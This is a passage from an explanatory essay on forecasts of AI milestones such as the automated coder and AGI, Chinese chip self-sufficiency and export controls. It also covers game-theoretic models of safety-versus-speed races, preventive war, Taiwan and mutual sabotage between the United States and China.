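# How forecasts of AI milestones affect great-power competition

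## The milestones, their forecast dates and the chips they depend on

An artificial intelligence (AI) timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a milestone, meaning a defined level of capability, such as being able to do all the programming at an AI company or nearly all the mental work that people do. Timelines are called short if they put the milestone within a few years and long if they put it a decade or more away. Forecasters disagree about the dates, in some cases by decades. Governments and companies still act on them, because decisions such as how many data centres to build, or which chips to let a rival buy, depend on some guess about what AI will be able to do and when.

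The rivalry between the United States and China depends most on whether the AI milestone comes before or after Chinese chip self-sufficiency, the point at which China can make advanced AI chips in quantity without foreign tools or parts. American companies and their suppliers in allied countries and Taiwan now control most of the supply of the best chips. If the milestone comes while this is true, the United States will probably reach it with far more computing power than China. If Chinese chipmaking matures first, that advantage may be gone by the time the milestone arrives. A shift of a few years in either forecast can therefore change what American export controls (legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or related services abroad) can achieve.

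### What the milestones are

Most public debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Both terms are loose, and each forecaster defines them differently. People who worry about a race between states often focus on the automation of programming, a narrower milestone that should come earlier.

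The best-known definitions of AI milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The group first forecast the superhuman coder, an AI system that does all the coding work of an AI company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. It now mostly forecasts the automated coder, which Lifland describes as similar but somewhat weaker. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder's arrival as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

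In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a superhuman AI researcher by a similar choice. The milestone is reached when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The group's forecast dates for AGI refer to "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

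If a milestone is defined by an employer's choice rather than a test score, nobody can reach it by training for the test. But no company will run the experiment, so outsiders may not know when AI has reached the milestone.

Coding gets this attention because AI research is largely writing and running code. If AI takes over that work, research speeds up and produces better AI, which speeds up research again. Forecasters disagree about how far this loop goes. Experiments still need computing power, and someone still has to choose which ones are worth running, a skill researchers call research taste. This question is known as takeoff speed, or how fast AI improves between the automation of coding and superintelligence.

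The loop matters to states because it could widen one country's small lead over another. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the gap between the best American and Chinese systems at about seven months. If the leader's research then ran at double speed for a year while the follower's did not, the leader would make two years of ordinary progress to the follower's one, and the gap would grow to nineteen months of ordinary progress. This calculation leaves out copying and theft, which could shrink the gap again. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself.

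### How forecasters arrive at a date

Most of the short timelines are based on trend extrapolation. The standard measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates the difficulty of a software task by how long it would take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already reached about 12 hours.

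That last number is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR has few tasks long enough that the newest models fail them, and people have often guessed how long the longer tasks take rather than measured it. To turn a horizon into a date for the automated coder, a forecaster must also decide how long a horizon the automated coder needs, and the AI Futures Project concedes that it is unclear whether any finite value is right.

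Partly for this reason, the group added a second method in August 2026, based on coding uplift, the factor *u* by which AI speeds up programmers. A value of *u* = 1 means no help. The simple version of the model assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady interval. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Growing *u* − 1 from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives the spring of 2028.

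Nobody knows today's uplift. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from that figure and keeping the other two guesses the same moves the date up to the autumn of 2027. METR's study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives the spring of 2029. The choice of estimate for today's uplift alone therefore shifts the date by about twenty months.

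One reader of the August post raised a more basic objection, that a speed-up multiplies human work, so even a large one produces nothing when there are no human programmers. The reply in the thread was that AI takes over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a fair proxy for how close AI is to doing all of it. I think this is plausible but unproven, because the last tasks AI takes over may be of a different kind from the first.

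A third method extrapolates revenue. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with the revenue of a leading AI company, about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, and projects that it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI, and growth this fast seldom lasts, so the Project gave the method only some weight. In August it reported that horizons, uplift and revenue all pointed to similar dates for the automated coder. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

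Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which the researcher Katja Grace asked AI experts about 32 milestones. She asked some of them for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of each milestone, and also asked for the probability by a fixed year. The article, written after ChatGPT's release, concludes that the experts' median forecasts were on the whole about right. For larger milestones, though, the wording of a question can change the forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median forecast was 2047 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for when they could do every occupation.

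On prediction platforms, members of the public post probabilities and revise them whenever they like. Metaculus is the most cited for AI. Its questions need strict rules for settling the answer, and these rules affect what a forecast date means. In Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a system counts from the day a talk, press release or paper describes it to the public. A company or state could keep such a system secret for months, so a government can't treat the forecast as the date when a rival will have one.

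### The dates, and how they have moved

The table gives recent forecasts and their dates. The automated-coder medians for Kokotajlo and Lifland are from April 2026; in August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts alongside "superforecasters", people with a strong record of forecasting on many kinds of questions. Its figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

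| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project: Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project: Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project: Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
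| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system that passes a set of language, mathematics and video-game tests | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system": a harder set of tests, including a robotic one | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI: better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes before 2100 |
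| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2047 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because since August the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, while the Metaculus dates carry no such condition. A median date can also differ from the most likely year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI overtakes humans during 2027, and many readers took this for the date the authors expected. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

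Forecast dates vary widely, even after accounting for different definitions of the milestones. An official can cite serious forecasters for either 2027 or 2050, depending on which date they prefer.

The forecasts have not converged over the past year. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that both men cut their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5, after METR revised its tests and new models kept to the faster trend seen since 2024. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

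On Metaculus, by contrast, the forecast date moved later. In a copy from August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of 19 April 2027, with the middle half of the forecasts between January 2026 and June 2030. By late July 2026, the site's list of questions showed 23 August 2028. The date moved back sixteen months in eleven months, so the expected wait grew from about twenty months to twenty-five. I doubt that this reflects disappointment with AI itself, because the question requires a single system to pass several rather dated tests, one of them modelled on a chatbot contest that has since lapsed, and companies have little reason to stage the demonstration. The forecast for the harder Metaculus question seems to have moved later too. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's August post read its median as February 2033 in early September.

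In November 2026, the AI Futures Project made its largest forecast revision. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Now all the forecasters thought it likely to arrive in 2027. Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on a composite of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress about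 1.7 times as fast as it used to be (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

I think this one report should count for less than the size of the revision suggests, though it is still the best outside look at the question so far. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so others cannot check the reasoning. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1, which leaves hardly anything to explain, to 2.9. The 80% figure is admittedly a guess. Even Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who agreed with many of the conclusions, wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. In the same statement,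 carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarized METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could by default accelerate further.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the tasks it completes in real work are far shorter than benchmark trends imply. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's chart would predict. These results may be compatible with METR's, because Naam uses little or no Anthropic data (Anthropic has not released comparable figures) and benchmark scores can rise faster than performance on messy work. But the automated coder has to do messy work, so Naam's evidence is arguably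 more relevant to that milestone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* takes an intermediate view, judging a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not and arguing that plans should work whether or not it arrives.

### The chips

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI systems, and it depends mainly on the number and quality of chips. It limits how large a model a company can train and how many experiments it can try. After coding is automated, much of a company's research staff would be copies of an AI, and compute would also limit how many copies could work at once.

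No single country makes these chips from start to finish. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon discs by lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating and chemical steps then carve the pattern into the layer beneath. Shorter wavelengths draw finer lines, which allow more transistors on a chip and reduce the electricity needed for each calculation. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in the best of them. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to ship them to China.

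A chipmaker without EUV can still draw finer lines than a single DUV exposure allows by exposing the same layer several times through slightly different patterns. Each extra pass takes more time and money and adds another chance of a defect, so fewer of the chips on each disc work. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses this method. Its customers include Huawei, the telecommunications company that designs the Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's. Forecasts also differ on when China will have working EUV machines of its own.

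Memory is the other bottleneck. A large model has to move billions of stored numbers from memory to the processor for each piece of output, so a fast processor with slow memory is idle most of the time. High-bandwidth memory solves this by stacking memory chips, linking them with thousands of vertical connections, and placing the stack right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. A country that mastered lithography could therefore still lack AI chips in quantity.

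This supply chain helps explain which countries appear in the evidence. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal calls the AI world bipolar. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15%. American organisations produced forty notable models in 2024, Chinese ones fifteen and European ones three. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan (which supplies chipmaking equipment and speciality chemicals) and South Korea appear as suppliers. They are not competing to build the first automated coder, but they can influence who has the chips to build it. Segal notes that other middle powers hope for a place in some part of the industry, and that they may never catch up if AI begins to improve itself.

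Each date in the table is a forecast for the first system anywhere, not the first in China, and the AI Futures Project's models rely heavily on data from American companies. Estimating a date for China requires adding a guess about how far it will trail. The seven-month figure describes the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026, not the gap after years of faster research on unequal numbers of chips.

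### Why an expected date matters to states

The date when a state expects a milestone can affect what it does. The date matters for judging who would lead when the milestone arrives. A government that expects the automated coder in 2027 can count the chips that exist today, while one that expects it in 2045 has to guess at factories nobody has planned. The date also determines which investments would produce results in time, since a chip plant takes years to build and a national lithography industry takes even longer.

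If a milestone is forecast to arrive soon, a country may be more tempted to attack, sabotage or blockade a rival before it grows stronger, though it also has less time to prepare. The forecast date also affects how risky it seems to slow down. A six-month delay for safety testing seems minor to a country that believes it is years ahead, but reckless to one that expects the decisive system next year and thinks its rival is seven months behind.

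## What formal models say about near and distant finish lines

Game theorists have modeled rivalries in which each side decides how careful to be, or whether to fight, based on what it expects the other to do. These models can show which beliefs would have to change before a cautious state became reckless or a peaceful one attacked. Their payoffs are invented, so researchers can't use the models to estimate how likely a war or an accident is.

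### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a ceiling *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

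If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team at safety level *s* that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. With enmity *e*, winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting a rival win. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and making those wins riskier reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and *μ* = 2, both teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero.

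Information makes this race more dangerous. If each team learns its own capability, weak teams take bigger risks, and the overall risk rises to 33%. If each also learns its rival's capability, the overall risk rises to 42%. The leader can then take precautions of up to Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it took more, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

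This result can be expressed in units of time. If full precautions take a year and the leader is seven months ahead of a bitter rival, the leader spends seven months on safety and skips the remaining five months of precautions. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument for racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his view that a healthy lead lets the leader "cash in" part of it for safety.

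The model does not include time, so the milestone's date matters only through the size of the lead when the milestone is reached. If Chinese chipmaking matures before then, the lead and the level of precautions could both be close to zero.

More information sometimes lowers the risk. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* = 1, it falls from 56% when teams know only their own capability to 42% when they know everyone's. Publishing an estimate of the gap between American and Chinese systems could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the two countries are and how much speed they gain by taking fewer safety precautions.

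### How many rounds remain

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, vary the distance to the finish line. Two developers race over *W* rounds towards a prize *B*, and in each round they also share a market worth *b*. A safe developer pays a cost *c* per round and moves at speed 1. A reckless developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. (In this model *s* stands for speed, not safety.)

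The table gives each developer's average payoff per round if nobody catches the reckless ones, with *c* = 1, *b* = 4, *s* = 1.5, *B* = 10,000 and a setback risk of 60%.

| Own choice, rival's choice | Payoff per round | Near: *W* = 100 | Distant: *W* = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, safe | *B*/2*W* + *b*/2 − *c* | 51 | 1.0 |
| Reckless, safe | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) | 61 | 0.97 |
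| Reckless, reckless | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/2*W* + *b*/2) | 31 | 0.80 |
| Safe, reckless | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the near race, a developer does better by being reckless whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 61 rather than 51 if the rival is safe, and 31 rather than 0.6 if the rival is reckless. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers end up with 31 when they could have had 51. In the distant race, a developer does slightly better by staying safe if its rival is safe, but it still turns reckless if it expects the rival to, so the safe outcome depends on trust.

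The same formulas give thresholds for the setback risk, *p*. In a near race, where the prize outweighs everything else, two safe developers earn more than two reckless ones when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, or 33% at these speeds. But safety spreads only if it also earns more on average when half the rivals are reckless, which requires *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, neither developer stays safe, even though both would be better off if they did. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because one reckless developer is enough to win the prize.

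In a distant race the prize hardly matters, so the speed advantage doesn't affect whether two safe developers do better than two reckless ones. The safe pair does better when *p* is above 2*c*/*b*, or 50%. Developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move can spread once *p* exceeds 25%. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking when *p* is between 25% and 50%, because the developers would earn more by being reckless.

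That advice is a poor guide to dangerous AI because the model counts only the developers' earnings and leaves out harm to anyone else. Its payoff formula is also questionable. A developer who copies a reckless rival is reckless from the second round on, but the formula omits that developer's risk of a setback. Including that risk would raise the 25% threshold to 50% and remove the case for encouraging risk.

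Whether a finish line counts as near depends on the prize per remaining round, *B*/*W*, compared with the ordinary profits of each round. With the numbers in the table, cheating on a safe rival is advantageous unless the finish line is more than 25,000 rounds away. If the prize were ten times as large, that threshold would be 250,000 rounds. A government that comes to believe a milestone will be decisive therefore has the same reason to hurry as one that learns the milestone is close.

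Developers in this model settle on a strategy by repeatedly copying whoever earns more. The United States and China will probably run this race only once, with nobody to copy. The model's payoff table therefore describes their incentives better than its predicted spread of strategies describes their behaviour.

### When rivals can see each other

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A state's performance *k* is again its capability minus its safety, but its chance of beating a rival with performance *k*′ is

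*e*^(*mk*) / (*e*^(*mk*) + *e*^(*mk*′)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and *m* is the race's decisiveness. A performance edge of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and over 99% at *m* = 50.

Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because a small sacrifice of safety then brings a larger increase in the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether states should want to know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut corners. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, knowing each other's capabilities makes states safer than knowing only their own when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and less safe when it is higher. States that don't know even their own capability are always at least as safe as those that know only their own.

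Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will think a race more decisive when they expect fast progress or feel sure of the key technical facts, as American and British officials did once physicists had narrowed their estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb. People who expect short AI timelines are often similarly confident that more compute and known methods will be enough. Someone who expects the automated coder in 2028 because the trend lines are smooth probably thinks the race is more decisive than someone who guesses the same date. A near date may therefore be less dangerous if nobody knows how to reach the milestone.

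The loser's conduct also matters in an extension of the model where both states run risky tests during the race. The danger grows with the loser's share of the total risk. Each state then bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival.

A related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examines when a state uses a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back unless it catches up. Export controls may therefore improve safety by keeping the lagging state weak, but they may also make it more hostile, which raises the risk in the other race models.

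### Fighting before the balance shifts

The race models leave out war. A state that expects to fall behind could attack while it still has a chance of winning, even if both sides would prefer a peaceful bargain. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon set it out in a 1995 article on rational explanations for war, and Robert Powell developed it further in 2006.

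In these models, a state that expects to weaken fights if it expects to lose more from the shift in power than from a war. Bas and Coe show in an appendix to *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* what the declining state loses when its rival acquires a nuclear weapon. The declining state then offers a bargain that reflects the new odds in a war, and the rival accepts. No war follows, so the loss consists of permanently worse peace terms.

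Suppose a state would lose 40 units if its rival reached the AI milestone first. A war would certainly prevent that loss but would itself lose the state 15 units. The state discounts the future by 10% a year. If *q* is the probability that the rival gets there first and *T* is the number of years until it does, the expected loss without a war is *q* × 0.9^*T* × 40. Only *q* and *T* vary in the table.

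| Years until the milestone | Probability that the rival wins | Expected loss | Cost of war | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50% | 2.4 | 15 | Peace |
| 5 | 50% | 11.8 | 15 | Peace |
| 2 | 50% | 16.2 | 15 | War |
| 2 | 30% | 9.7 | 15 | Peace |

At a probability of 50%, war becomes the choice with the smaller loss when the milestone is about two years and nine months away. At 30% it never does, because even an immediate loss would be only 12.

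For China, *q* in this calculation is the chance that the United States arrives first with a large lead, which falls if Chinese chipmaking matures before the milestone. For the United States, *q* is the chance that China arrives first, which rises in the same case. A ten-year delay in the milestone may therefore reassure Beijing and alarm Washington.

A state that could still stop its rival next year has a reason to wait even after the inequality favours war, because the forecast may be wrong. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches another's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence and holds off attacking until success seems imminent. Because the state sees progress late or misjudges it, it may be surprised by a finished weapon or go to war against a programme that was not close to producing one.

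Some evidence supports this pattern. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* describes a test of such a model on 219 cases, in which preventive attacks were associated with estimates that a country was close to having a weapon. The association fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that the estimates caused the attacks. Intelligence agencies may watch most closely the countries that their governments already want to attack, and leaders who have decided on war may prefer alarming estimates.

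In a separate paper, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and unlikely in between. A late deal has to be more generous and relies on the threat of immediate attack, while an early deal relies on sanctions. A state that expects a more generous offer later will refuse the early one and keep building. If AI works the same way, both an attack and a deal would become more likely as a milestone approaches.

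### The argument about Taiwan

Commentators often apply this reasoning to Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips for American companies. If Beijing expected those chips to give the United States a decisive AI system soon, it might blockade or invade the island to cut off the supply. Rendall and colleagues argue more cautiously that an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

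The argument is weakest for the nearest dates. A blockade stops new chips but not those already running in American data centres, which would supply most of the computing power if the milestone were a year away. Suppose that cutting off Taiwan would prevent a quarter of the loss with two years to go, 80% with five and all of it with twenty. In the example above, with *q* at 50%, the blockade would then be worth about 4, 9.4 and 2.4 respectively, all less than the 15 lost in a war. These percentages are guesses, but they illustrate why a blockade might be most tempting when the milestone is several years off, close enough to frighten Beijing but far enough away for new chips to matter.

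How much China would lose in a war over Taiwan also depends on chips. Taiwan's chip factories need foreign machines, parts and engineers, so China probably could not keep them running after an invasion, and both countries would lose the supply. That loss is one more reason for China not to attack, but only while it needs foreign chips and tools. The danger to Taiwan could therefore rise if the milestone is near, because waiting would be riskier for China, or if China becomes self-sufficient in chips before the milestone arrives, because it would then lose less by fighting.

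Politics may matter more than either effect. Beijing wanted control of Taiwan long before anyone forecast an automated coder, and a move against the island could have many causes. The argument also depends on Chinese leaders believing that a decisive milestone is near. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, though they say this could change if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. By then, however, the American data centres would already have their chips, so this objection and the one about timing reinforce each other.

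### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If states have a motive to stop a rival's AI project, the threat to do so might keep anyone from starting a race. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage it, with cyberattacks on its training runs or, at the extreme, strikes on its data centres. Expecting this, no state would make the bid.

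A state loses less by carrying out sabotage than by going to war, which makes the threat more believable but restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a state loses 3 units by carrying out sabotage that reliably prevents the loss in the earlier example. The sabotage would be worth doing up to eighteen years before the milestone, and states might attack each other's projects constantly. But sabotage may only delay a project. Moving the milestone from two years away to three reduces the expected loss by 1.6 units, less than the 3 lost by carrying out the sabotage. The calculation changes if the extra year lets the saboteur catch up, which is quite possible when the lead is seven months.

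Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be effective, and strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney published a reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in April 2025. The same month, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described what would have to change for the scheme to meet the conditions for deterrence.

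Each side must also be able to see how close the other is. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what the model inside it can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could not measure the company's acceleration precisely. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less access and more reason to assume the worst. If AI research sped up sharply after coding was automated, a government might also have too little time to notice a clear sign and agree on a response before its rival gained a decisive lead.

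Making AI projects more visible would help with this, but the other models suggest it has drawbacks. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that in a decisive race between hostile states, open information leads close rivals to cut corners. Bas and Coe find that better monitoring of nuclear programmes, though governments intend it as a check, may encourage them. Deterrence by sabotage works best if visibility reveals a large gap or a project that can still be stopped, and worst if it reveals that two states are nearly level and close to finishing.

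### Whether the first arrival would be decisive

All these calculations depend on how much the winner gains. The strongest claim is that the first state with AGI or superintelligence would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies this as one of four assumptions behind the case for racing. The others are that AGI is feasible soon, that control of it matters greatly for national security, and that a rival is racing or probably will.

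They describe the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. They stress that only the order of these numbers matters. If a lone racer got less than 3, because the lead was temporary or the accident risk too high, neither state would gain by racing while the other held back. Each would still race if it expected the other to, since 2 is better than 0. The game would then resemble the distant race in Han and colleagues, where a safe outcome is possible but depends on what each side believes about the other.

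Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that AI development is hardly a race unless the winner gains a decisive advantage, just as countries don't race to reach a certain level of GDP. Without that advantage, they argue, the losers could catch up or resist the winner together.

Those who think the first state to reach advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage argue that AI could speed up AI research, turning a lead of months into an enormous gap in ability. Rendall and colleagues report fears that the resulting systems could find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the nuclear deterrent that now protects a weaker state.

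Fearon, whose work on commitment problems underlies the case for preventive war, doubts that this would happen. His essay *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* appears in RAND's 2025 collection *The Artificial Intelligence Race and International Security*. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that nuclear forces could be protected by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He and other sceptics also point out that a brilliant idea still has to go through procurement and production. Other critics think spies would soon copy whatever the winner had.

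Fearon's point about production seems strong for the first year or two after a milestone, since new weapons need factories and tests. It is weaker if AI also speeds up manufacturing, or if the decisive weapon is software. He also asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair answer to anyone who would ignore the risk, but it gives no reason to think that a decisive advantage is probable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who contributed to the reply, question whether the winner could dominate, so one can accept that superintelligence is dangerous without believing that it would be decisive.

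A state that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent has the same reason to attack preventively as one that is right. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. They also criticize Aschenbrenner for seeming to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. The more convincingly American officials say that the winner will take everything, the more reason China has to stop the United States from winning.

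In *Racing Toward Clarity*, an essay in the same RAND collection, Sarah Kreps is more hopeful, arguing that developing AGI faster could make the rivalry more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among those who think AGI could reduce the misperceptions that lead to war. If much of the danger comes from not knowing what AI can do, a shorter period of ignorance might be safer. But the rivals could also learn that they are nearly level. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this knowledge makes a decisive race more dangerous and an indecisive one safer on average. Kreps's argument is therefore more convincing if Fearon is right that reaching AGI first would decide little.

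### One shared date

The race models allow for uncertainty about capability or luck, but not for disagreement about when the race will end. In Han and colleagues' model, both developers face the same *W*. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues have no end date, and their teams agree on the range that capabilities are drawn from and on how performance turns into victory. Bas and Coe's model comes closest to including such disagreement, because one state has to guess at the other's progress, but both states agree on what the finished weapon would do.

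In April 2026, Kokotajlo put the automated coder about two years away and Lifland about four, even though they work in the same group and use much the same data. If that milestone is the shift in power in the war example, and the rival has a 50% chance of winning, the expected loss from waiting is about 16 on Kokotajlo's date and 13 on Lifland's. The loss from war is 15, so a government would attack if it believed Kokotajlo's forecast and wait if it believed Lifland's.

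Two governments' forecasts are likely to differ by more than two colleagues' do, because governments have different secrets and advisers, and each must also guess what date the other believes. Suppose Washington expects the milestone in 2035 and Beijing expects America to reach it in 2028. American officials would see no reason to offer reassurance or concessions yet, while Chinese officials might think they had little time left to act. If each government instead expected to win comfortably, neither would feel much pressure to attack, but both would refuse to slow down.

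A shared estimate would let each state predict what the other was likely to do, which the models assume it can. It would not necessarily bring peace, because two states that agreed on a date of 2028 might both race.

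## What earlier weapons forecasts did to rivalries

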